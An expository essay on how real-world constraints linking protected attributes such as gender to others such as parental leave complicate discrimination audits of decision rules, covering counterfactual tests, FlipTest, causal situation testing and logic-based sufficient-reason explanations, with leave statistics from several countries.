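# How real-world links between protected and other attributes affect the analysis of discrimination

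## The ways parental leave, pregnancy and gender are linked

Discrimination, in law and moral philosophy, means treating people worse because of a trait that should not count against them, such as gender, race or religion. The obvious way to test whether an employer, a bank or a computer program discriminates is to ask whether the trait affected the decision. This test is harder to apply when the trait is linked to other facts about a person that may legitimately count. Only women become pregnant, and in most countries women take far more leave after a birth than men do, while an employer may have ordinary reasons to consider a long absence. A decision based on leave can therefore affect mostly women even if nobody considered gender, and gender discrimination can be mistaken for a decision about leave.

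A decision rule maps a person's attributes, such as "female", "works part-time" and "met this year's goals", to an outcome, such as "bonus" or "no bonus". A manager following a habit and a program trained on past decisions both apply decision rules. A protected attribute is a trait that, by law or ethics, should not count against a person in a decision. Which traits to protect is open to argument. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, find it natural to protect "on maternity leave" along with gender, but they warn against protecting everything connected with a protected attribute. A person on maternity leave must also have a job, for example, and nobody would want to forbid employers to consider whether someone has a job.

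The law of many countries recognises both direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, as when a firm pays a bonus to men but refuses it to women with the same record. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral criterion that disadvantages a protected group without justification. For example, a firm that refuses the bonus to everyone who was away for more than two months may be discriminating indirectly if most of those people are women and the firm has no good reason for the cut-off. Courts have disagreed about whether using a criterion such as pregnancy is direct or indirect discrimination.

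A constraint is a rule that excludes some combinations of attributes, for example "anyone on maternity leave is employed". A combination that satisfies all the constraints is a possible case. Two yes-or-no attributes have four combinations, but if only women may take a certain leave, "man who took it" is excluded and three possible cases remain. Constraints can link two protected attributes (gender and pregnancy) or two unprotected ones (sick leave and employment). According to Cooper and Bousdira, there is the most room to misjudge fairness when a constraint links a protected attribute to an unprotected one, such as gender to leave.

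### Where the links come from

Cooper and Bousdira name two sources of constraints, the way data is encoded and the real world. Real-world constraints need dividing further, because biological facts, laws and habits differ in how firmly they hold and in who could change them.

Some constraints come from how records are kept. Software often uses one-hot encoding, which turns a category into several yes-or-no columns, one for each value, with a "yes" in exactly one of them. Suppose a personnel file has one column for "male" and another for "female". If we assume for simplicity that every employee is one or the other and not both, only two of the four possible combinations can occur. A single column would hold the same information without the constraint. Other constraints follow from what the attributes mean. Suppose an adoption file records whether the child is the same race as the first parent,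 whether the child is the same race as the second, and whether the two parents are the same race as each other. If any two of these are true, so is the third, which rules out three of the eight combinations.

Pregnancy implies being female because of biology, so changing the law cannot remove the link. In a dataset, the link holds only to the extent that the "female" column follows biological sex. If the column records the gender that people declare, a pregnant employee may be listed as "male".

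Laws and employer policies link attributes when they reserve something for a particular group, or require or forbid it for that group. Japanese law provides maternity leave from six weeks before a birth to eight weeks after it, according to *事業所調査 結果概要*, the workplace results of a survey by Japan's health and labour ministry (厚生労働省). Because this leave is for the person who gives birth, "took maternity leave" implies "woman". The implication depends partly on statute, so it can fail in other countries. The OECD policy brief *Paid leave for fathers* lists Denmark as a country where one parent can transfer part of maternity leave to the other, and men can also take some of it in Chile.

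A company's own policies can add further constraints. Cooper and Bousdira imagine a company that records four things about each employee: gender, part-time work, recent parental leave before a birth and recent parental leave after it. Its policy requires women who give birth to take both leaves and bars part-time men from taking both. In the formal version, eleven of the sixteen combinations remain possible. An employee who took just one of the two leaves must be a man. A part-timer who took both must be a woman, while a full-timer who took both could be either. Deleting the gender column would therefore hide the gender of only some employees.

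Where both parents may take leave and mothers take most of it, every combination of gender and leave is still possible, since some men stay at home for a year and some women take no leave. Social practice in such a country creates a correlation between gender and leave, which supports a guess about an individual but never a deduction. Cooper and Bousdira treat constraints as a special case of correlations, in effect the case in which the guess is always right, and they restrict their analysis to constraints that the analyst knows beforehand. That restriction matters when applying their results, because most of the link between leave and gender today comes from social practice.

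Many of these links also hold in only one direction. Where the law reserves maternity leave for mothers, "took maternity leave" implies "woman", but "woman" implies little about leave, because many women have no children, or had them long ago or while working for another employer. In symbols, with *ℓ* for having taken the leave and *f* for female, the constraint is *ℓ* → *f*. This is equivalent to "not *f*" → "not *ℓ*", which means that a man has not taken the leave. It does not imply *f* → *ℓ*, so one cannot conclude that an employee who has not taken the leave is a man. An unprotected attribute from which one can infer a protected one, with certainty or with high probability, is a proxy. Having taken maternity leave is therefore a perfect proxy for being a woman, but not having taken it is a very poor proxy for being a man.

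### Who may take leave and who does

Maternity leave is tied to giving birth, while parental leave is for childcare and in many countries is open to either parent. According to the OECD, its member countries' laws in April 2024 reserved an average of 25.4 weeks of paid leave for mothers and 12.7 weeks for fathers, and left another 26.6 weeks, about two fifths of the total, for couples to divide as they chose. Mothers take most of this shared leave.

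The share of parental leave users who are women varies by country. According to the OECD's *Parents' use of childbirth-related leave* (2026), which compiles official records mostly for 2024, men make up at most 5% of the people using paid parental leave in Austria, Czechia and New Zealand. In Sweden, which has a single parental leave scheme and no separate maternity leave, men are about 45% of users. Luxembourg is the only country in the data where men are the majority, at 59%.

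Counting the men and women who use parental leave makes it look more equally shared than it is. Swedish parents can spread their leave over several years and many short blocks, so a father who takes a few weeks and a mother who takes most of a year each count as one user. Swedish men take 31% of leave days. In Luxembourg, most male users choose part-time or split leave, while most female users take it full-time.

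The OECD ranks Japanese fathers' individual leave entitlement as the most generous among its members after adjusting for the rate of pay, at the equivalent of 31.1 weeks on full earnings. But in fiscal 2025, 50.9% of men took childcare leave, compared with 88.3% of women, according to 厚生労働省's *「令和７年度雇用均等基本調査」結果を公表します* (2026), the ministry's announcement of its yearly survey, which drew usable answers from 3,291 workplaces. The percentages cover women who gave birth while employed and men whose partners gave birth between October 2023 and September 2024, and count those who had started or applied for leave within a year of the end of that period. Women who resigned before the birth are excluded, so the figure for women describes only those who stayed in their jobs.

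Mothers in Japan take much longer leaves than fathers. Among parents who came back from leave in the year to March 2025, 厚生労働省's workplace results imply that 96.6% of the women and 20.9% of the men had been away for three months or more. If these shares and the take-up rates are applied to 100 working mothers and 100 working fathers, about 139 of the 200 would take some leave, and 63% of those would be women. About 96 would take three months or more, and 89% of those would be women. These estimates are rough because the take-up rates and the lengths come from different groups of parents, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The same law governs both short and long leaves, but taking any leave is a weak proxy for gender in Japan and taking three months or more is a strong one.

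In Japan's national civil service, men are now almost as likely as women to take childcare leave, but their leave is much shorter. In fiscal 2024, 86.1% of eligible men on the regular staff took at least a day of leave. The average leave was 2.6 months for men and 16.4 months for women, according to 内閣人事局・人事院's *国家公務員の育児休業等の利用状況に関する調査結果について* (2025), a survey by the government's two personnel bodies.

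### How the law changes the link

A single law can create or abolish a constraint on how parents divide leave. Australia used to offer 18 weeks of parental leave pay and a separate two weeks of "Dad and Partner Pay". In 2022 its government announced that it would merge them into 20 weeks for couples to share as they liked, which, according to the OECD's *Trends in leave entitlements around childbirth annex*, removed the separate entitlement for fathers. European Union law instead reserves some leave for each parent. A 2019 directive required member states to give each parent four months of paid parental leave by August 2022, at least two of which the parent cannot transfer to the other.

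Practice changes more slowly than the law, and it is harder to say how much of the change is due to the law. Québec started its own parental insurance plan in 2006. The OECD reports that the share of eligible fathers there who used leave, or intended to, rose from 28% in 2005 to 93% in 2022. Attitudes to fatherhood surely changed too over that period, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effect from the plan's. Figures from Norway are stronger evidence of the law's influence. In 2022, 90% of Norwegian fathers took parental leave, and 70% took exactly the number of weeks that the law reserves for them. It is hard to see what besides the quota would lead so many families to choose the same length.

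Money seems to matter as well. In Korea, 40,320 men drew parental-leave benefit in the first half of 2026, or 38.8% of all recipients, according to 서울신문's newspaper report *남성 육아휴직 40% 육박, 올해 사용자 ‘역대 최대’ 전망* (2026), which mentions higher benefits and wider support as reasons for the growth. Men's share has risen by more than 20 percentage points since 2010. In Japan, 0.12% of fathers took leave in fiscal 1996 and 17.13% in fiscal 2022, and the share then rose to half in three years. Part of that last rise may come from a change in the count, since from fiscal 2023 the ministry has included a short leave for fathers just after the birth.

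Austria, much like Germany, grants couples extra months of leave if both parents take a share, yet men's share of leave-takers in Austria has hardly changed since 2010. The OECD lists the usual obstacles to fathers taking leave: ideas about who should look after a baby, fear of damage to a career, and the smaller loss of household income when the lower earner, usually the mother, stays at home. A statute that opens leave to men removes the legal constraint at once, but the correlation between leave and gender may stay almost as strong as before. Anyone analysing a decision therefore has to judge how strongly "took leave" indicates gender from the country, the year and the length of leave in question.

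### A firm with 200 employees

A hypothetical firm has 200 employees, half of them men, and must decide who gets a bonus. The law allows only women to take a three-month parental leave, and ten of the women have taken one.

| Gender | Three-month leave | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Man | No | 100 |
| Woman | No | 90 |
| Woman | Yes | 10 |
| Man | Yes | 0 (impossible) |

For clarity, the example assumes that parental leave is reserved for women. The assumption comes from Cooper and Bousdira, who use it in a two-attribute example about a bonus, and the headcounts are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A real law of this kind would conflict with the European directive, and the closest equivalent in most countries is maternity leave. Under this assumption, anyone who takes parental leave is certain to be a woman. Under Swedish or Japanese practice, the last row would include a few men,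 and every inference drawn from leave would need a percentage.

With the reservation in force, the link between leave and gender runs one way. All ten employees who took the leave are women, so anyone who took it is certain to be a woman. Only 10% of the women took it, so an observer can infer little about leave from gender. Of the 190 employees who took no leave, 90 (47%) are women, which is close to their share of the whole firm, so an observer can infer almost nothing about an employee's gender from the fact that they took no leave.

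The zero in the last row differs in kind from the other numbers because it would stay zero even if the firm hired a thousand more men, all with newborn children at home.

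## Testing a decision by changing gender alone

If a firm pays a bonus to a man and refuses it to a woman whose record is otherwise identical, gender seems to be the only possible reason for the difference. The unawareness test applies this reasoning by requiring that people who differ only in protected attributes get the same outcome. Let *p* stand for a person's protected attributes, *u* for all the others, and *κ*(*p*, *u*) for the outcome that a decision rule gives. The rule passes if *κ*(*p*, *u*) = *κ*(*p*′, *u*) for every *u* and every pair of values *p* and *p*′. It fails if there is even one counterexample, in which two people have the same unprotected attributes but get different outcomes. Cooper and Bousdira call the second person in such a counterexample a witness.

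An auditor who suspects a human manager of gender discrimination has to search the personnel files for a man and a woman who are otherwise alike, and two employees are rarely similar enough. A computer program is easier to audit because it can be run on any record, including an invented one. The auditor copies a woman's record, changes "female" to "male", leaves everything else unchanged, and compares the two outcomes. Themis, an early testing tool, automates this procedure. According to *FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024), the procedure is still the main way researchers test software for discrimination against individuals.

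A program that does not take gender as an input always passes this test, because changing gender cannot affect its outcome. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) point out in *FlipTest* that such a program can still disproportionately harm women by using attributes correlated with gender. These correlations also cause a problem when a program does use gender, because changing gender alone may produce a record of someone who cannot exist.

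### Missing men and female husbands

In the firm with 200 employees, the law allows only women to take the three-month leave. Suppose the firm pays the bonus to every man and refuses it to every woman. For each of the 90 women who took no leave, the auditor can point to 100 men who have the same record and received the bonus. For the ten women who took the leave, a witness would have to be a man who also took it, which the law doesn't allow. Cooper and Bousdira observe that no witness can therefore prove the decisions about these ten women unfair, even though the firm considered only gender.

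This firm's decisions about the other 90 women reveal how it decides. But if it refused the bonus only to women who took the leave, its decisions about all 200 employees would match those of a firm that refuses the bonus to anyone who took the leave. No study of the outcomes could then distinguish the two firms.

If a program decides who gets a bonus, an auditor can enter the impossible case of a man who took maternity leave and check the result. He gets a bonus if the rule denies bonuses only to women who took the leave, but not if it denies them to everyone who took it. If someone wrote the rule by hand, the result at least reflects its wording. If the program learned the rule from past decisions, the result is much less informative because the training data contained nobody like him.

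Changing gender alone can also wrongly suggest discrimination when the change creates an impossible person. Cooper and Bousdira describe a program that reads separate "male" and "female" columns and pays a bonus to men who met their goals and to women who met theirs. Everyone in the example is one or the other, so the program pays everyone who met their goals. But if an auditor changes only the "male" column from yes to no, the result is an employee with no gender, and the program refuses that employee the bonus. Comparing only possible cases (the constrained unawareness test) would prevent this false alarm, though it would not supply the missing man in the leave example.

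The best-known case in real data comes from the Adult dataset, a set of US census records that researchers use to train programs to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One column gives the person's sex and another gives a family relationship, such as "husband" or "wife". Changing only the sex in a married man's record produces a female husband. No woman in the data is listed as a husband, so a program trained on these records has to extrapolate, and the auditor may mistake the effect of the contradictory record for the program's treatment of women.

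### One hundred cases judged by hand

Yu and colleagues tried to measure how often changing sex alone misleads an auditor. Their tool, FairLay-ML, trains several prediction programs on a dataset, creates test pairs using a method similar to Themis's, and lets the user edit any attribute of a record. They applied it to the Adult dataset with sex as the protected attribute, drew 100 test cases at random, and checked by hand how natural each pair was. Where other attributes depended on sex, they could adjust those too and see whether the result changed.

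One of the men in the sample was a Black cleaner who worked 80 hours a week and was recorded as a husband. The program predicted an income above $50,000 for him, but an income below it when the researchers changed only his sex to "female". When they also changed "husband" to "wife", the program again predicted the higher income, so they counted the apparent sex discrimination as a false positive.

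In the reverse case, a false negative, changing sex alone makes no difference to the decision, but a difference appears after the other adjustments. This could happen if a program uses "husband" as a proxy for being a man. It would then treat a female husband as favorably as a male one, and the bias would show only when "husband" was also changed to "wife".

Yu and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 20.4% and a false-negative rate of 27.5%. They give no counts, but if the rates have their usual meaning, only one way of dividing 100 cases into actual positives and actual negatives fits both rates.

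| Result of changing sex alone | Discriminatory once adjusted | Not discriminatory once adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Different outcomes | 37 | 10 |
| Same outcome | 14 | 39 |

In this reconstruction, the test flagged 47 cases as discrimination, 10 of them wrongly, and missed discrimination in 14 of the 53 cases it cleared. An auditor who relied on it would have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

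The sample is too small for the exact percentages to be meaningful. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 34% for the false-positive rate and 17% to 41% for the false-negative rate. The study also covers only one dataset and one protected attribute, and it reports no second judge to check the classifications. This last limitation is the most serious, because the "correct" answer in each case depends on which attributes the judge thought should change along with sex.

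A classroom exercise in the same paper suggests that people disagree about this. Seventeen students started from a man's record, changed the sex to female, and looked for further changes, up to seven in all, that would turn a favourable prediction into an unfavourable one. Nine succeeded, using between two and seven changes. In 12 assessments of these nine records, fellow students always considered the new person realistic, but in six they thought she was no longer close to the original man. One student had changed the level of education, for example. Students also disagreed on whether a separated person could still count as a wife or husband. Most students also tried changing the person's race to Black, after which a difference in outcome could no longer be attributed to sex in particular.

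I would not apply the two rates to any other audit. The cleaner's case is better evidence than the rates because anyone with the program can repeat it, and one such case is enough to show that changing sex alone can produce a false alarm.

### Adjusting whatever depends on gender

The most direct fix is to list the attributes that depend on gender and change them along with it. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a program, Remi, that does this. Remi changes the protected attribute, then applies a list of rules to the others, such as "if a man becomes a woman, 'husband' becomes 'wife'". It runs the original and changed records through the program under test and marks the pair as fair if the outcomes agree and unfair otherwise. It then trains a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, to describe the people for whom the outcomes differ.

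One demonstration uses a small artificial hiring program that reads only the rank of an applicant's college (1 is best) and years of experience. The program hires anyone from a college ranked 5 or better, and anyone else whose score, experience minus college rank, is above −5. Because it doesn't read ethnicity, changing ethnicity alone can never change its decision. In the simulated population, however, belonging to one ethnic group worsens an applicant's college rank by five places. An applicant outside that group with 13 years of experience and a college ranked 16th scores −3 and gets the job. The paired applicant from the disadvantaged group has the same experience but a college ranked 21st, so they score −8 and don't get the job.

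Among 30,000 simulated applicants, Remi found 2,250 for whom the decision changed in this way. Its rules can also serve as a guardrail that withholds a decision and passes the case to a person. In this program, the guardrail missed only two of the 2,250 cases, but it also stopped 2,670 applicants for whom the decision had not changed.

The method depends on the list of rules. In the hiring program, Akash and colleagues could read the dependency off the code that generated the applicants. For the neural networks that others had already trained on the Adult dataset, they had to rely on known constraints, such as the one between sex and "husband". They acknowledge that some of their pairs may be invalid because nobody knows all the dependencies.

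Parental leave also shows that a constraint may not determine which adjustment to make. If an auditor turns a woman who took the women-only leave into a man, the auditor must remove the leave from the record. If the auditor turns a man into a woman, the law allows her to have taken the leave or not, and the program may treat the two cases differently. Only ten of the firm's 100 women took the leave, so an auditor who always chose the more common value would never create a woman who had taken it, and would miss a rule that penalises those women.

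### Matching women to men

Black and colleagues avoid the list of rules by using the men in the data as a guide. Their method, FlipTest, pairs each woman with a male counterpart so that the total difference within pairs is as small as possible. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem, after the problem of moving goods from many sources to many destinations at the lowest cost. With *n* women *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and *n* men, FlipTest looks for the one-to-one matching *G* that minimises

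(1/*n*) Σ *c*(*x*ᵢ, *G*(*x*ᵢ)),

where *c* measures how different two people are. In their experiments, Black and colleagues add up the differences between the two people's attributes and square the sum. Exact matching becomes slow on large datasets, so they train a neural network to turn a woman's record into a realistic man's record while changing it as little as possible.

The next step is to compare outcomes within the pairs. Black and colleagues call the women who succeed where their male counterparts fail the positive flipset, and the women who fail where their counterparts succeed the negative flipset. If the matching is exact, the size of the positive flipset minus that of the negative one equals the number of successful women minus the number of successful men, because in every other pair both people succeed or both fail. Flipsets of equal size therefore mean that women and men succeed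 at the same rate. Even then, the program may be treating some women and some men unfairly if both flipsets are large.

A simulated hiring program used work experience and hair length, and was trained in a way that encouraged similar hiring rates for women and men. In a test, it hired 30% of 10,000 women and 27% of 10,000 men. FlipTest found 1,215 women who were hired while their counterparts were rejected, and 715 who were rejected while their counterparts were hired. The favoured women had much longer hair than their counterparts and slightly less experience. The program had kept the hiring rates close by rewarding long hair, which disadvantaged short-haired women and men.

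These flipsets are too large to be just noise. Black and colleagues matched two samples of 10,000 points from the same distribution and got flipsets of 167 and 148. A perfect method with unlimited data would find no differences between such samples.

FlipTest needs no theory of how gender affects hair or experience, and it avoids female husbands because its counterparts resemble real men. But it needs a measure of how different two people are, and Black and colleagues admit that there are "no easy answers" about which people are similar. The method may pair a woman with a different man if one year of experience counts for as much as twenty centimetres of hair instead of ten.

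In the 200-employee firm, every possible counterpart for a woman who took the leave is a man who did not. If the firm refuses bonuses to everyone who took leave, FlipTest will put all ten of these women in the negative flipset, whatever measure of difference it uses. The test can show that the women were refused a bonus their counterparts received and that the two groups differ in leave, but not whether the leave justifies the refusal. Black and colleagues therefore treat a flipset as a reason to investigate further. They add that even a gap in work experience, normally a good reason to prefer one applicant, may be a poor one if discrimination caused the gap.

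### Asking what gender would have changed

In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) distinguish two ways of imagining a person with a different gender. The first changes gender and holds all else equal (*ceteris paribus*), as the unawareness test does. The second also changes the attributes that gender would have affected (*mutatis mutandis*). They prefer the second, arguing that being a woman affects a person's education, career and income, so a man with the same salary as a given woman may not be in the same position.

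Alvarez and Ruggieri's method extends situation testing, which holds all else equal. If a woman complains about a bank, ordinary situation testing finds *k* women and *k* men whose finances resemble hers and compares the two groups' refusal rates. A higher rate for the women is evidence of discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri keep the group of women but choose the men differently. They estimate what the complainant's finances would have been if she were a man, then look for men whose finances resemble that estimate.

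The estimate requires a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes influence which, together with an equation for each influence. The first step is to find the part of the woman's salary and savings that the equations do not attribute to gender. Her gender is then changed to male, and both amounts are recalculated with that part unchanged. In one example, a woman with a salary of $35,000 and a bank balance below $8,000 has a male counterpart with a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852. The simulated bank lends when salary plus five times the balance exceeds $225,000, so it would refuse the man as well. A richer male counterpart therefore does not by itself make the woman a victim of discrimination.

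In a simulated population of 5,000 applicants, with groups of 15, the adjusted test flagged 288 of the 1,712 women. Ordinary situation testing flagged 55, all of whom were among the 288. It did not flag the other 233 because the bank had refused 92% of the women similar to them and 99% of the men with similar finances. The adjusted test flagged them because the bank had refused only 5% of the men who resembled their imagined male counterparts.

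Alvarez and Ruggieri built the simulation so that being a woman lowered salary and savings. Because the adjusted test used the same equations, it was almost certain to find more cases than the ordinary test. Their other experiment, which applied an admission rule they devised to the records of 21,790 law-school applicants, is more informative. For race, the adjusted test flagged 256 applicants and the ordinary test flagged 33, but for gender they flagged 78 and 77. Whether the adjustment matters thus depends on how strongly the assumed equations connect the protected attribute to grades and test scores.

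They want the parties to a dispute to agree on a causal model, but they do not claim that anyone can know the true equations, and they recognise that several models may fit the same data. An employer and an employee who disagree about why women earn less will probably disagree about the model too. Even when the test flags a case, the bank may be able to justify using salary and savings.

Black and colleagues found some evidence that the choice of method does not always matter much. Using law-school data, they replaced Black applicants with white counterparts in two ways, once with a published causal model and once with their own matching. A program that predicted whether students would finish in the top half of their class treated 811 applicants worse than their counterparts by the first method and 835 by the second. The two groups were similar but not identical, and the methods might not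 agree on other datasets.

### When adjusting excuses discrimination

The more attributes an auditor changes along with gender, the more differences could justify an unequal outcome. Adjustment can even hide a rule that openly treats women worse. Suppose an employer hires men who score at least 60 on an entrance test but requires 70 from women, and that women score ten points higher than men on average, with the same spread. The employer hires a man who scores 65 but rejects a woman with the same score, and the unawareness test detects this.

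An auditor who adjusts the score to what the woman would have got as a man compares her, with her 65, to a man who scored 55. The employer rejects both. Every such pair gets the same decision, because the man's score is ten points lower than the woman's and so is the pass mark for men, at 60 rather than 70. FlipTest would make the same pairs if it matched people on their scores, and counterfactual situation testing would do so if its causal model attributed the ten points to gender. Both methods would then clear an employer whose rules explicitly set a higher pass mark for women.

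With parental leave, the employer has a different excuse. Suppose a Japanese firm promotes men who have taken a year of leave but not women who have done the same. An auditor who changes one of these women's records to match a typical father's will also shorten the leave, perhaps to a few weeks. The firm can then blame her longer absence for its decision to promote the father and not her. A father who was promoted after a full year of leave would disprove this, but the comparison no longer includes him. Such men are rare in Japan but they exist, so an auditor should look for them before adjusting the leave. They cannot exist in the 200-employee firm, so the auditor has to judge that firm's decision in some other way.

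Holding too many attributes equal can make a disparity between groups look weaker. Black and colleagues simulated two groups of 10,000 people, one of which tends to have more prior arrests, and a program that rates people as high-risk mainly if they have two or more arrests. FairTest, an older method that compares people with similar numbers of arrests, found an overall disparity but a weaker one in every subgroup it examined. FlipTest, which compares each person with a counterpart whose number of arrests is adjusted to the other group's pattern, found 2,572 people whom the program rated high-risk but whose counterparts it rated low-risk, and nobody for whom the reverse was true. Black and colleagues conclude that comparing people with similar numbers of arrests makes sense if arrests are a strong indicator of reoffending, but is harder to defend for an attribute unrelated to crime.

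The same question arises in court when judges choose a comparator, the real or hypothetical person of the other sex whose treatment they compare with the claimant's. Few people would object to changing "husband" to "wife", which only removes a contradiction from the record. But changing the length of someone's leave, a salary or a test score assumes a view about whether the decision-maker was entitled to rely on that fact, which is often the point in dispute.

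## Judging a decision by its reasons

An auditor can ask which facts about a person were enough to settle the decision, instead of imagining the same person with another gender. If missing the year's goals alone is enough to lose the bonus, an employee who missed them would have lost it regardless of gender. Logicians have defined this idea exactly, first for attributes that can occur in any combination and later for attributes linked by constraints. Their "reasons" are facts that guarantee an outcome under the decision rule, and need not match what a manager had in mind.

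### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of a person's attributes that guarantees the outcome whatever the other attributes are. "Minimal" means that the set would no longer guarantee the outcome if any attribute were dropped from it.

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) illustrates the idea with an imaginary college. It admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three conditions: they passed the entrance exam, they are male, or they come from a rich town. Gender and home town are protected. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich town. "Good grades and male" is a sufficient reason for admitting him, and so is "good grades and rich town". "Good grades, male and rich town" also guarantees admission, but it isn't a sufficient reason because it isn't minimal.

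Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected attributes, one or several at once, could change the outcome. This is the unawareness test applied to one person. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains a protected attribute. Bob's admission is therefore biased. His home town would still get him in if he were a woman, and his gender would still get him in if he came from a poorer town. He would be rejected only if both changed, so an auditor who changed one protected attribute at a time would miss the bias.

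The proof starts with the case where some sufficient reason contains no protected attributes. Everyone with the same unprotected attributes then shares that reason and gets the same outcome. Conversely, if everyone with the same unprotected attributes gets the same outcome, those attributes together guarantee it, and removing the unnecessary ones leaves a sufficient reason with no protected attributes.

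An unbiased decision can still show that the rule behind it is biased. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. One sufficient reason for admitting her is "good grades and passed the exam", which includes no protected attribute, so her admission is unbiased. Another is "good grades and rich town", which does include one. A second theorem of Darwiche and Hirth states that if any sufficient reason for any decision includes a protected attribute, the rule makes a biased decision about somebody. Here, two women with good grades who failed the exam would get different decisions if only one came from a rich town.

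A decision can have exponentially many reasons, so listing them all may be impractical (Darwiche, 2020, *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*). Darwiche and Hirth instead compute a single formula that sums up every sufficient reason. Once the rule is expressed as a suitable logical circuit, this takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

The first theorem implies that the two approaches are equivalent when every combination of attributes is possible, so examining the reasons for a decision can't change the verdict on it. The approaches can give different verdicts when some combinations are impossible.

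### Leaving out the impossible cases

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, require a reason to guarantee the outcome only in cases that can occur. In one of their examples, a company shortlists graduates according to the courses they took, and nobody can take Artificial Intelligence without Probability. If such constraints are ignored, the only sufficient reason for shortlisting a certain student is that she took Probability and Artificial Intelligence but not Logic. With the constraints, "took Artificial Intelligence but not Logic" is enough. Gorji and Rubin prove that for every reason found without the constraints, there is one found with them that uses the same attributes or fewer.

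Under their definition, a program's answers for impossible people don't affect the reasons for its decisions, but they can affect whether it passes the plain unawareness test. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, prove that whenever the constraints create a proxy, two rules can agree about every possible person even though only one passes the plain test. They start with a rule that passes and reverse its answer for one impossible person, such as a man on maternity leave.

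Restricting reasons to possible cases also creates new reasons, some of which can mislead an auditor. Suppose the firm with 200 employees pays its bonus only to men and refuses it to a woman who took the three-month leave. "Female" is a sufficient reason for refusing her. But "took the leave" is now a sufficient reason too, since everyone who took the leave is a woman and the firm refuses all women. Because this second reason contains no protected attribute, if we carried over Darwiche and Hirth's criterion unchanged, we would have to call the refusal unbiased, even though the firm considered only gender.

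### Preferring the broader reason

"Female" and "took the leave" differ in how many possible cases they explain. Gorji and Rubin considered requiring reasons to be as general as possible but decided against it, because a more general reason can be longer. They trained a decision tree on the records of 6,945 patients with head injuries to predict whether a patient would do well. For one patient, they found two reasons for the prediction, both of which included the patient's motor response and pupil reaction. The first also required the patient to be in the first of seven age bands, while the second required only that the patient not be in the sixth or seventh. The first reason is shorter and the second applies to more patients, and Gorji and Rubin keep both.

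Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, require reasons to be as general as possible. If a rule gives the same outcome to all women, they argue, it is redundant to add that it gives this outcome to pregnant women. This requirement can greatly shorten a list of reasons. Suppose a rule depends only on the last of eleven attributes, and this attribute is present exactly when at least five of the other ten are. For a person with all eleven, the decision has 253 sufficient reasons: the last attribute alone, and each of the 252 ways to pick five of the others. Only the last attribute meets the requirement.

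Cooper and Bousdira build their account of fairness on the same idea. Let *x* be the person whose decision is in question and *S* a set of attributes. The coverage of *S* is the set of possible cases that agree with *x* on every attribute in *S*:

cov(*S*) = { *y* possible : *y* and *x* have the same values on *S* }.

A set *A* subsumes a set *B* if cov(*B*) ⊆ cov(*A*), and it does so strictly if the two coverages also differ. A prime-implicant explanation is a sufficient reason that no other sufficient reason strictly subsumes. It is fair if it contains no protected attribute. A decision can then get one of three verdicts:

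- It is universally fair if all its prime-implicant explanations are fair.
- It is existentially fair if at least one of them is fair.
- It is unfair if none of them is.

In the firm that pays only men, "female" covers two possible cases, a woman who took the leave and a woman who did not. "Took the leave" covers only the first case. "Female" therefore strictly subsumes "took the leave" and is the only prime-implicant explanation, so the refusal is unfair. The auditor reaches this verdict without finding or inventing a man who took the leave.

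Subsumption depends on which cases each reason covers, not on the number of cases or employees. If each of two reasons covers a case that the other misses, both remain, even if one applies to ninety employees and the other to two.

### A training course and maternity leave

One of Cooper and Bousdira's examples is a free training course for people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave. Maternity leave is the protected attribute. Only an employed person can be on maternity leave, so there are three possible cases.

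| In employment | On maternity leave | Free course |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | (impossible) |

An auditor who ignores the constraint has to consider an unemployed person on maternity leave, whom the rule as written would turn away. Being unemployed then doesn't guarantee a place, and the only sufficient reason for admitting the person in the first row is "not employed and not on maternity leave". This reason contains the protected attribute, so the decision looks unfair.

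Among the three possible cases, "not employed" is enough to guarantee a place, and it is the only prime-implicant explanation. The two refusals are also universally fair. For the woman on leave, "on maternity leave" guarantees refusal, but it covers only her row, while "employed" covers her row and the one above it. The rule amounts to "the course is for the unemployed", and mentioning maternity leave changes no one's outcome.

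### An adoption agency

The opposite mistake is also possible. Cooper and Bousdira imagine an agency that uses the adoption file described earlier, which records whether each parent is of the child's race and whether the parents share a race. They assume that the agency may legitimately favour parents of the child's race but may not consider whether the parents match each other, since doing so could discriminate against mixed-race couples. Only the match between the parents is therefore protected. The agency approves a couple if both parents match the child, or if neither does but they match each other. Since any two matches imply the third, only five cases are possible.

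| Child and first parent match | Child and second parent match | Parents match | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No | No |

The last two columns are identical. The agency approves couples of one race and refuses mixed-race couples, however complicated its rule may look.

An auditor who ignores the constraint finds only one sufficient reason for the approval in the first row, that both parents match the child, and calls the decision fair. Among the cases the constraint allows, "the parents match each other" is also a sufficient reason. It covers the first and fourth rows, while the auditor's reason covers only the first. The match between the parents is therefore the only prime-implicant explanation, and the decision is unfair.

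Comparing possible cases exposes this rule, because the last two rows differ only in the protected attribute and have different outcomes. But it doesn't show anything wrong with the approval in the first row, since parents who both match the child must also match each other.

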